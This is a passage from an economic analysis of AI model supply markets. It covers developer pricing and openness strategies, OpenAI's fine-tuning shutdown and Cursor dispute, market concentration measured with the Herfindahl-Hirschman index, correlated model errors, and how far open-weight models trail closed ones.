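| Defend | 0.21 | 2.5 | 0.36 | 1.7, 7.6 | 8.1 |
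| Dominate | 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4, 13.6 | 9.5 |

The developer switches from Harvest to Defend when *k* passes about 0.19, and to Dominate at about 0.24. As learning gets stronger, the model therefore becomes less open and then more open. Users fare worst under Defend, where the product is about half as good as under Harvest in both periods.

### The openness trap

A government might respond to Defend by requiring full openness. In this illustration, the requirement would work well against a defending developer because the fee would stay the same, adaptation would become cheaper, and the deployer could move to the rival.

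The result is less certain when the developer was charging a low fee. It did so only because it expected to keep the customer. Full openness makes that impossible, so the developer raises its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. With *k* at 0.26, first-period quality falls from 5.4 to 3.1, while second-period quality rises only from 13.6 to 14.1. Total welfare, the sum of all three companies' profits and the benefit to users, falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

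However, the requirement lowers welfare only when *k* is above roughly 0.257, and the analysis covers values only up to 0.267. With *k* at 0.25, the developer would also have chosen the low fee, yet the same requirement raises welfare by 6%. In a variant with a slightly lower high fee, Xu and colleagues add a running cost equal to 5% of the deployer's revenue per use, and this cost alone turns the welfare loss at 0.26 into a gain.

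The trap also depends on experience with one model being useless with others. When Xu and colleagues let past use lower the cost of adapting the rival's model too, the welfare loss disappears once this effect is about 2% as strong as the effect on the original. Most of what a company learns about testing an assistant or labelling examples probably carries over much better than that. The trap is therefore a weak argument against a disclosure rule, though it is a reason to watch how developers change their prices after one is introduced.

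A subsidy for using AI can fail in a similar way. In another example, the developer responds to a subsidy of 0.5 per use by raising its fee from 0.8 to 2.5 and restricting openness. The deployer then pays 2.0 after the subsidy, up from 0.8. This happens only for some values of *k*; for others, a small subsidy benefits everyone except perhaps the taxpayer.

### When one company owns both the model and the product

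If the developer buys the deployer, the fee between them disappears, and adaptation becomes more worthwhile. In the main version of the analysis, the merged company also uses only its own model, even if a rival's would be cheaper to adapt. Whether the merger helps depends on which effect is larger.

In the illustration with fees of 2.5 and 0.5, the merging companies gain if *k* is above about 0.12, but users lose unless it is above about 0.17. The merger raises total welfare if *k* is above about 0.18, because the deployer's experience with one model is then worth more than the freedom to switch. The harm is smaller, or the gain larger, if the merged company can use a rival's model for part of its work.

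### How far to trust the theory

Xu and colleagues assume that the competing models are equally capable before adaptation. This is a strong assumption in a market where Claude Haiku 5.5 overtook Cursor's Composer 2.5 on score and cost within seven months. A large enough gap in capability would outweigh any amount of experience. The assumption fits best when several suppliers' models are good enough for the job.

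The deployer in the analysis also considers only the current period's profit when choosing how much to adapt the model, so it never holds back to avoid becoming dependent. A careful company might use a cheap model while keeping its work easy to move to another, which would make the low-fee strategy less profitable for the developer. The analysis leaves out deployers that avoid the fee by downloading the weights and running the model themselves.

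Nobody has measured *k*. Xu and colleagues suggest randomly assigning teams different amounts of practice with one model, then comparing how much it costs each team to adapt that model and a rival's to the same standard. The evidence that experience matters is indirect. They cite a survey of 100 chief information officers by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that investments in prompts, safeguards and agent programs can make switching more expensive. They also cite research showing that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can alter which model scores best. Testing another model with a prompt that a company has refined for its current one may therefore give misleading results.

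### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it also shut out those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of planned shutdowns. Fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models they came from.

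OpenAI told customers in an email, quoted by the software company Tessl, that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats". This is a good reason to stop fine-tuning for tone or layout, but a weaker reason to stop fine-tuning for private judgments like those of Bridgewater's investors. A specialised model learned those judgments better than any general model could from instructions.

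In the theory of Laufer and colleagues, when costs rise with the square of the improvement, the deployer's best improvement is (1 − δ)/(2*c*₁), where *c*₁ is its cost factor (0.025 in the earlier example). That amount doesn't depend on how good the base model is. So for a better base model to make fine-tuning pointless, as OpenAI's argument requires, it must also make each further improvement harder or less valuable. This may well be true of following a format, where a model can't improve once it gets the format right.

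Customers objected on OpenAI's developer forum. In a thread called *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one asked whether the money spent on fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted when OpenAI retired that model. The same customer noted that few models could be fine-tuned anyway, with supervised fine-tuning available only for GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement learning only for o4-mini. Others complained of steep price rises for new models and guessed that OpenAI was short of computing power. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer wrote that the decision weakened the main appeal of OpenAI's services. These few posts don't show how many businesses relied on fine-tuning.

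The worry about wasted money was reasonable. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini on 23 October. It promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants, but may give only two weeks for previews. It can also retire models with less notice for safety or legal reasons.

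Six months' notice can leave a specialised model little time to save more than it cost. The contract assistant in the earlier example cost $60,000 to specialise and saved 11.9 cents per clause. If the notice had arrived on the assistant's first day of use, the assistant would have processed 600,000 clauses before the shutdown and saved $71,400, only $11,400 more than it cost. The company also couldn't train a replacement on the same service after January 2027.

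OpenAI's decision fits poorly with the three strategies in Xu and colleagues' analysis. Fine-tuned models tie customers to a supplier, so ending the service weakens that tie. A customer who is about to lose a fine-tuned model has to redo the work anyway, and can compare other suppliers while doing so. OpenAI may have decided that the service cost more to run than the loyalty was worth. Xu and colleagues also assume that a developer can't take openness back. That is true of published weights, but a developer can close a hosted training service whenever its contracts allow.

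### Cursor changes hands

Cursor depended on other companies' models in two ways. It sold access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others in its programming tool, and it built its own Composer models on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. In 2026 its relationship with one of those suppliers nearly ended because Cursor had a new owner.

SpaceX announced in a June regulatory filing that Cursor would become its wholly owned subsidiary, according to WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). The purchase closed on 14 August. At the end of November, SpaceX renamed the product after its own Grok models, and Cursor's *Composer* page now reads "Cursor is now Grok Build".

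Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide any new models in the meantime. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it was not confident SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, would keep to OpenAI's terms. It wrote that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, his AI company, had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

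Cursor's contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI wrote that it was giving the longest notice the contract provided for, which came to 76 days. Cursor was a large customer and had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years, but it got less than half the notice that OpenAI promises any customer before retiring a generally available model.

The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). The agreement adds protections on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs. Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family. Its terminal version also supports Anthropic and Google models, as well as several open-weight models, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX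 rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

This outcome is consistent with the idea that a company gets better terms when it can walk away. OpenAI would have lost a tool that many programmers use every day, while Cursor had other suppliers and a model of its own. But the companies haven't published the price or the full terms, so outsiders can't tell which side gave up more. The dispute also involved broken contracts and a lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI, which neither theory includes.

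In their analysis of mergers, Xu and colleagues raise the concern that a merged company will stop using rival models. In this case, the merged company wanted to keep using them, but OpenAI, a rival, threatened to withdraw its models. Customers would have been affected in a similar way, except that they could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly at its standard prices.

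Anthropic continued to supply Cursor throughout. The market research firm IDC (2026) considers Anthropic's access to SpaceX's computing power a plausible reason. If so, a deployer's supply of models can depend on deals between other companies.

### Suppliers that become competitors

Programming tools are the clearest case of model developers entering their customers' market. Cursor helped OpenAI and Anthropic by bringing their models to programmers. It then had to compete with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which became major businesses for both companies, according to a WIRED article that TraeAI reposted.

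A developer has an advantage in such a contest because it doesn't pay its own list price. Suppose that a programming tool costs $20 a month, that a typical customer uses tokens with a list price of $12, and that the developer spends $5 to serve them. (These figures are invented.) An independent tool company earns $8 before its other costs, and the developer earns $15 on the same subscription. If the developer cuts its price to $12, it still earns $7, while an independent company that matches that price earns nothing.

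Users benefit from the lower price for as long as it lasts. The developer risks losing business, because other customers may wonder whether it will enter their market next and move some of their work elsewhere. This risk is probably a greater deterrent in small fields, where selling tokens brings in more than a new product would.

Competition can also make it hard to tell why a supplier acts as it does. OpenAI said it left Cursor because of broken contracts. That may be true, but IDC noted in September that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex.

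Cursor had already reduced its dependence by training Composer. It says it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total computing power. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* quotes Cursor as saying that the purchase gives it access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world". Cursor escaped its dependence on model suppliers largely by being bought by one, an option few deployers have.

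### What a deployer can do to protect itself

The cheapest precaution is a test set that the deployer stores on its own computers. The company with the contract assistant could run its several hundred marked clauses through any new model in an afternoon and estimate how much accuracy it would lose by switching. The tests should not exist only on a supplier's platform, because the supplier may close it. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close its Evals service for testing models, along with its stored, reusable prompts, on 30 November. Customers had almost six months to move their material, but a company that had forgotten about an old project could have lost it. A test set only measures the loss from switching and does not reduce it, and lawyers have to keep the set up to date as the policy changes.

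Keeping training data in a portable form reduces the cost of switching models. Labelling 3,000 clauses accounted for $30,000 of the $60,000 spent on specialising the contract assistant. If the company keeps the clauses, verdicts and reasons in ordinary files, it can fine-tune another base model without paying the lawyers again. It can also reuse its instructions, and any connections that follow an open standard such as the Model Context Protocol. The fine-tuned weights are less portable, because the company may not be able to get them from a hosted service, and an adapter trained on one base model generally won't work on another. If a supplier's model produced some of the labels, the company should check whether the supplier's terms allow it to train other models on them.

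A second supplier turns the threat to leave into a credible one. The company could send 5% of its clauses to another developer's model, which would keep the connection working and show how the prompt needs to change. Whether that is worth the expense depends on the risk. If *p* is the yearly chance of losing the main supplier at short notice, and a working backup would reduce the resulting loss from *L*₁ to *L*₂, the company should spend at most

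*p* · (*L*₁ − *L*₂)

a year on it. With a 10% chance and losses of $120,000 and $20,000 (invented figures), the limit is $10,000. This ignores any better price that the company might negotiate because it has an alternative. But splitting the work also means that staff learn less about each model, and two suppliers may rent computing power from the same cloud provider and fail together.

Downloadable weights give the strongest protection against a shutdown, because a developer can't delete copies that other people hold. Moonshot could stop releasing models without affecting the copy of Kimi K2.5 that Cursor already has. But it can be expensive for a company to run a model on its own server. The server in the earlier example costs $3,000 a month, while using the general model for the company's 100,000 clauses would cost $2,000, so the server costs $1,000 a month more at that volume. Paying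 an inference provider by the token would be cheaper, and the company could change providers while keeping the same model. However, downloaded weights don't improve over time, and the developer may keep its next model closed, as Meta did with Muse Spark. Xu and colleagues also point out that testing routines and staff expertise can remain tied to one family of models even when the weights are free.

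Contract terms can cover some of the remaining risk. A deployer can ask for a longer notice period, a limit on price rises and continued access to a retired model. OpenAI offers some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, at a negotiated price. Companies that might be sold should pay particular attention to clauses on changes of ownership, because such a clause let OpenAI give Cursor notice. Small customers usually have to accept the standard terms, and even a good contract mainly gives a deployer more time to switch models. For a company that needs four months to test and move to another model, 76 days would not have been enough.

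## Measuring how concentrated the supply of models is

A deployer can threaten to change suppliers only if another company sells a model that is good enough. The deployer's bargaining position therefore depends on how many companies can afford to train such models, and on whether that number is growing or shrinking.

### Why supply might concentrate

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) see strong pressure for the market to concentrate in a few suppliers, because economies of scale and scope favour the developer that can spread its training costs over the most customers and uses.

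High fixed costs matter more when they rise as the market grows. Spending on computing power for frontier models rose about 3.1-fold a year over roughly 15 years. Training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 took an estimated $130 million of computing power. At the same rate of growth, a frontier training run in 2026 would cost about $3.8 billion.

If developers together earn *M* a year after running costs, and each must spend *F* a year to stay at the frontier, the market can support at most *M*/*F* of them. If *M* is $40 billion and *F* is $4 billion (invented figures), it can support at most ten. If *M* then doubles each year while *F* triples, it can support at most four after two years. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether *M* or *F* will grow faster.

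Skilled researchers are scarce and want to work where they can use the most computing power, so a newcomer has to pay extra to hire them. Customers' habits also protect the leading developers. Korinek and Vipra give less weight to user data, because it is not the main source of improvement in models. They worry more that a developer could use its best model to speed up its own research, which could widen a small lead.

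Their other main concern is vertical integration, where one company owns several stages of the supply chain. A cloud company with its own model could deny computing power to rival developers, or build its model into office software that people already use. Vertical mergers can also lower prices, because two companies no longer each add a profit margin.

### What has happened since

Korinek and Vipra's own paper contains some of the best evidence against rapid concentration. When they wrote their first draft, in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. A year later, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4 in a public ranking based on users' votes. OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 18 months. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

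The market still hasn't tipped to a single winner. Meta released a closed model called Muse Wonder in October 2026, and *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) places it at the frontier alongside models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If developers' use of their own models for research gives the leader a growing advantage, that advantage has not yet been large enough to stop the others from keeping up.

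The expectation that costs would keep newcomers out has held for closed models. Demirer and colleagues counted ten developers of closed models on OpenRouter in both April and December 2025, by which time the number of open-weight developers had reached 75. Some of those 75 had modified other companies' models instead of pretraining their own. Meta's arrival at the frontier isn't evidence that entry is cheap either, since Meta has a huge advertising business to pay for it.

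Vertical integration has also continued, with Amazon investing in Anthropic and SpaceX buying Cursor. Few newcomers could match the spending commitments that the largest technology companies are now making. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items.

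The $3 trillion overstates the barrier to entry. Much of the capacity will be used for answering requests instead of training models, and a newcomer can rent computing power from most of these companies. But a newcomer that rents may depend on a competitor for its most important input, and long leases leave less capacity for later entrants. If demand is lower than expected, the same buildings could make entry easier, because their owners would have to rent out spare capacity cheaply.

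### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

Competition authorities often summarise a market with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all the suppliers' market shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. With shares in percent, a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so one firm with 60% adds 3,600 points, while six firms with 10% each add only 600 in total. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Dividing the index by 10,000 gives the chance that two randomly chosen dollars went to the same supplier.

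Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, publishes figures suited to this calculation. Its AI Gateway passes requests from customers' software to models from many developers. The shares below are for June 2026 and come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026).

| Developer | Share of spending | Points | Share of tokens | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
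| Anthropic | 61% | 3,721 | 32% | 1,024 |
| OpenAI | 16.1% | 259 | 10.3% | 106 |
| Google | in the last row | | 24% | 576 |
| DeepSeek | in the last row | | 22.6% | 511 |
| All others | 22.9% | 160 to 345 | 11.1% | 14 to 63 |
| Total | | 4,140 to 4,325 | | 2,231 to 2,280 |

The last row of developers shows a range because Vercel doesn't report every share. It does report that four US developers took 95% of spending, which limits what the unreported shares could be. The uncertainty has little effect on the index for spending, because Anthropic alone accounts for most of it. The gateway is about as concentrated as a market with 2.4 equal firms when measured by spending, and one with about 4.4 when measured by tokens.

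### Choosing the layer and the unit

The two totals differ so much because Anthropic's tokens are expensive. Spending shows who earns the money that could pay for the next model. Token counts are a better guide to how much work would stop if a supplier failed, but they measure work imperfectly. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, used about twelve times as many tokens per request as Kimi K2.5 because customers gave it long agent tasks.

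How important open-weight models look depends on whether one counts tokens, spending or users, so people can cite the measure that suits their case. In June, these models processed 29% of the gateway's tokens but took just under 4% of spending, and roughly one in eight of its enterprise customers used one in production.

Whether supply is becoming more or less concentrated can depend on the unit of measurement. In July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), Anthropic's share of spending rose to 65.1% while its share of tokens fell to 29.8%. The HHI for spending rose to at least 4,430, while the HHI for tokens fell to roughly 1,800 to 2,000.

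An analyst also has to decide which companies to count as a single supplier. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that OpenAI's own products took 39% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023 and Microsoft's took 30%. Counted separately, the two companies add 2,421 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (1,521 for OpenAI and 900 for Microsoft). But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and counting the two companies as one supplier with a 69% share adds 4,761 points.

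Concentration also varies along the supply chain. An estimate from early 2024 gave Nvidia 98% of the market for graphics processors in data centres, which alone adds 9,604 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. That market excludes the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves, so the index for all AI processors would have been lower. For applications, the right market is usually a single use, such as legal research or programming, because a lawyer can't replace a research service with a coding tool.

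### One gateway is not the whole market

Vercel's customers are mostly software teams that build and run applications. The data leave out ChatGPT subscriptions, Google's use of Gemini in its own products, and companies that buy directly from a developer. Vercel values every token at its published price, so the spending figures ignore discounts. The shares for open-weight models cover only four developers that serve their own models through the gateway, which probably makes those shares too low.

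The leading supplier differs in other sources. In the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's survey of technology chiefs at large companies, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, OpenAI had about 56% of spending. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, Google's models drew more spending on OpenRouter than Anthropic's for the first time that year. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* covers only startups, so it excludes Google. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI split that 89% equally, they would add about 3,960 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

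A market can be less concentrated overall than within any group of its customers. Suppose three groups of customers spend equal amounts, and three developers each receive 60% of the spending in a different group and 20% in each of the other two. The HHI is 4,400 within each group but only 3,333 overall. An overall figure could therefore hide the fact that most buyers of one kind rely on one supplier.

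Demirer and colleagues found this pattern on OpenRouter in 2025. The HHI was between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, and close to 8,000 for translation, but much lower for all uses combined. Two firms with shares of about 89% and 11% would give an HHI of 8,000.

Prices can be low even when supply is concentrated. Translation was the most concentrated use, yet its customers paid an average of only $0.17 per million input tokens, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimisation. Many models can translate well enough, so a supplier that raised its price would probably lose customers quickly. The HHI doesn't capture this competition because it includes only the suppliers that people use, not those they could easily switch to.

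### How quickly the leaders change

Demirer and colleagues (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2026) collected prices and usage from OpenRouter's public pages and from archived copies, with daily figures from January 2025. To compare prices at equal capability, they added scores from Artificial Analysis that combine eight tests. The scores covered about half of the models but 87% of the tokens. Programming made up nearly half of recent usage, so the data describe software developers better than businesses in general.

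The ten most-used models of December 2025 accounted for about 60% of usage that month, up from about 30% in September. None of them existed in February. The leading developer also changed during the year, with Anthropic's share peaking at 50% early on and Google's passing 40% mid-year.

A new model often takes its customers from an older one made by the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, and other developers' models lost hardly any use. The pattern was similar on a larger scale on Vercel's gateway. In July 2026, 81% of its tokens went to models that had not been on it six months earlier, but Anthropic had taken more than 60% of spending in every month measured. A regulator who relied on the turnover of models would overestimate competition between companies.

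The finding that most firms concentrate their use on one model comes from an earlier version of the study, which also used records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. At the time, only OpenAI's models were widely used on Azure, so customers had less choice there than in the market as a whole. The share of firms using only one model also fell, from over 75% in mid-2023 to just over 50% two years later.

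Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that by 2026, high-volume workloads used more than 30 models on average. This is compatible with the Azure result, because counting firms gives a small business the same weight as a huge one. In July, three in five of the gateway's larger teams shifted at least a quarter of their usage between models. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) puts the half-life of a model on the gateway at six weeks.

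Customers elsewhere switch models more slowly. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* (2026) reports that GPT-4o was still the most common model in the requests it examined for March 2026, nearly two years after the model's release. Vercel's and OpenRouter's figures therefore probably overstate how readily other customers would leave a supplier.

### Why cheap models had a small share

Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same test scores. They estimated this with a regression that predicts the logarithm of a model's price from its score and other features. Being open-weight lowers the logarithm by about 2, which multiplies the price by *e*⁻² ≈ 0.14. Yet the open-weight share of tokens on OpenRouter rose only from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, and fell back to 25% by December.

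Customers took prices into account. When several companies offered the same open-weight model, a 10% lower price was associated with roughly 11% more tokens. This is partly because OpenRouter's software uses price to help choose a seller for each customer.

Demirer and colleagues suggest two explanations. Tests may not measure abilities that matter in practice, or customers may distrust open-weight models because of privacy concerns, weaker support or an unfamiliar brand. Events in 2026 help distinguish between these explanations, because distrust should fade slowly, while a better model can win customers within weeks.

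| Month (2026) | Open-weight share of tokens on Vercel | Open-weight share of spending on Vercel |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | just under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

The August figures come from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). In October, heise online (2026) reported that open-weight models' share of tokens had passed 70%. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that their share on OpenRouter reached 69.1% in one week of mid-2026. Demirer and colleagues used OpenRouter data, so the low share they observed no longer holds even in their own source.

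Such a fast rise counts against distrust as the main explanation, at least among customers who use gateways. It also followed the release of stronger models. Moonshot and Z.ai, which make Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, accounted for more than 90% of the growth in open-weight models' share of spending in July. Their new models cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. Customers paid much more for open-weight models that could do harder work, which suggests that weaker capability had limited demand for other open-weight models. Distrust may still matter in large companies, since only one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers used an open-weight model in June.

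Open-weight models may also need more tokens per task. A model that costs 90% less per token but needs three times as many tokens saves only 70% per task. Neither gateway publishes the cost of completed tasks, so nobody can tell from their data how much of the gap this explains.

The gap between tokens and spending needs less explanation. If open-weight models have a share *s* of tokens and a closed model's token costs *r* times as much, the open-weight share of spending is

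*s* / [*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)].

Vaughan-Nichols calculates that *r* was about 7.8 in August. At that value, open-weight models with 56% of tokens receive 14% of spending, as Vercel reported. At the same prices, they would need about 89% of tokens to receive half of spending.

Open-weight models could limit what other developers charge even if they earn little. Patience argues that they don't need to win market share to set the price. That argument fits what happened at the cheaper end of the market, where the average price paid per token on the gateway fell by 13.6% in July and another 23.2% in August (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). The July fall came entirely from customers moving work to cheaper models.

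The argument is weaker for the most difficult work. Korinek and Vipra described competition so fierce in 2024 that prices barely covered running costs. But in July 2026, Anthropic's tokens cost 4.4 times the average of other companies' tokens, up from 3.4 times in June, partly because its expensive Claude Fable 5 had returned to the market. In coding agents, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens, but Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending, even though its customers could have switched to a much cheaper model.

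### When many products share one base

Market shares can understate concentration when products that look separate rely on the same underlying model. Cursor's Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2.5, so a flaw in Kimi could affect both, but a list of products by brand would count them as independent.

Products built on the same model can also stop working at the same time. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within four days it was receiving 22 requests on Vercel's gateway for every 100 sent to Claude Opus 4.8. On 12 June, a US export-control directive took effect and Anthropic suspended everyone's access to the model until 1 July. Open weights protect against this kind of shutdown, but every copy of a model still makes the same mistakes.

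Suppose that three employers use AI to screen job applications, and that each system wrongly rejects 10% of good candidates. If the systems make their mistakes independently, all three reject the same good candidate only

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

of the time. If the employers use identical systems, it happens 10% of the time. Researchers call this kind of dependence on one system algorithmic monoculture.

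| Good candidates wrongly rejected by | Independent systems | Identical systems |
|---|---|---|
| Any one given employer | 10% | 10% |
| At least one employer | 27.1% | 10% |
| All three employers | 0.1% | 10% |

Each employer sees the same error rate in both cases, so none of them would notice the difference by testing its own system. A candidate who needs only one job is much better off with independent systems. But if a payment must pass three banks' fraud filters, independent filters stop 27.1% of good payments, while identical ones stop only 10%. Whether monoculture does harm therefore depends on whether a candidate or payment needs approval from just one system or from all of them.

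Real systems usually fall between these extremes. If two systems each have an error rate *p*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, both are wrong on a share

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

of cases. With *p* at 10%, this is 1% when the errors are unrelated, 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and 10% when the systems always fail together.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes. They compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same design had more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models also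 had highly correlated errors, even when their developers and designs differed.

A deployer that adds a second supplier as a safeguard may therefore get less protection than it expects. But the 60% figure covers only cases where both models were wrong, so it is not the correlation *ρ* in the formula. Some of the agreement may also come from errors in the tests. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will both choose the true answer and be counted as making the same mistake. This would affect the most accurate models most, because they make few other mistakes.

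Products built on the same model can behave differently after adaptation, and only testing the finished products on the same cases can show how much. *Picking on the Same Person*, the 2022 paper on shared models, compares how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen if the failures were independent. If three hiring systems each wrongly reject 10% of the same 10,000 good candidates, and their errors are independent, all three will reject about 10 people. If all three actually reject 300, shared failures are 30 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. The employers would have to pool their results to find this out, because each sees only its own 1,000 mistakes.

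## Measuring how fast capability spreads

Employers that use the same AI model for hiring share its mistakes, but they also get software that none of them could have trained alone. Asking separately who can use an ability, who can modify it and who can produce it helps in judging how far it has spread.

Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model that Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them per token. Anyone can use it by paying an inference provider. A small firm can also run it itself, because two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold the model, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Modifying it takes more hardware, although LoRA reduces the amount. Few organisations could produce a similar model, and most of the hardware for doing so is in the United States.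 Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone there and about 10% to China, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*.

| What an organisation gets | Can it use the model? | Can it modify the model? | Can it produce a similar one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Yes, while the developer allows it | Only if the developer offers fine-tuning | No |
| Weights | Yes | Yes, within the licence | No |
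| Weights, training data and training code | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough computing power and skill |

In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models that come with their training data and code. Prominent examples are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the usual definition of open source requires.

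### Why access and the leaders' advantage can grow together

The number of organisations able to produce a given capability grows as training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two causes. Better chips provide more computation per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from each computation. If *i* is the amount spent, *f_h* converts money into computation and *f_a* converts computation into performance, then

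*p* = *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*)).

Both functions improve over time. Training a model to 93% accuracy on a standard image recognition test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

The improvement has an access effect, because more organisations can afford to reach a given level of capability. It also has a performance effect, because any budget, from the smallest to the largest, now buys a better model.

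Suppose that a model's score is 10 · log₁₀(*E* · *i*), where *i* is spending in thousands of dollars and the efficiency *E* starts at 1 and rises tenfold each year. (These figures are invented.)

| Year | Cost of reaching a score of 60 | Company spending $10 million | Leader spending $1 billion | Leader tripling its spending each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | $100 million | 50 | 70 | 74.8 |
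| 2 | $10 million | 60 | 80 | 89.5 |
| 3 | $1 million | 70 | 90 | 104.3 |

At first only the leader can score 60. Two years later the company can too, but by then the leader is at 80 and still 20 points ahead. If the leader triples its spending every year, which is close to the historical rate for frontier models, its lead grows to almost 30 points in the same two years. The company also takes longer to catch up, needing 24 months to match the leader's first score and about 30 months to match its second.

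A lead matters less when a task has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing. If finding a renewal date takes a score of 60, the company has caught up for good in year 2. But Pilz and colleagues expect even a small lead to be worth a lot in share trading or litigation, where the reward comes from beating an opponent. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models, describes both effects in the current market: closed models keep making new tasks possible, while open ones sharply cut the cost of tasks already within reach.

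The basic version of the theory assumes that organisations use only models they have trained themselves. With open weights, the company in the example could download a model that scores 60 as soon as somebody released one, without waiting two years. How soon others can use and modify a capability therefore depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

### How far open-weight models trail

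In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. Raschka took the best open-weight model's score, found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it, and counted the days since.

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. A deployer that relies on open-weight models but can't use Chinese ones, perhaps because of a customer's rules, is therefore about six months behind instead of three.

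The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by another 29 days because no better open-weight model appeared. This lag grows by a day every day and drops when a stronger open model comes out, so it depends partly on the measurement date.

Measuring the lag in days can also hide the size of a capability gap. Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model, scored 368, which is 31 points more than Kimi, and Kimi scored 14 points more than Ergo. Both gaps correspond to roughly three months because closed models improved faster in the later period. Past lags also don't show when an open-weight model will reach 368. The lag has varied a good deal. Using a similar method, *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it at almost ten months in December 2024 and at two to three and a half months more recently.

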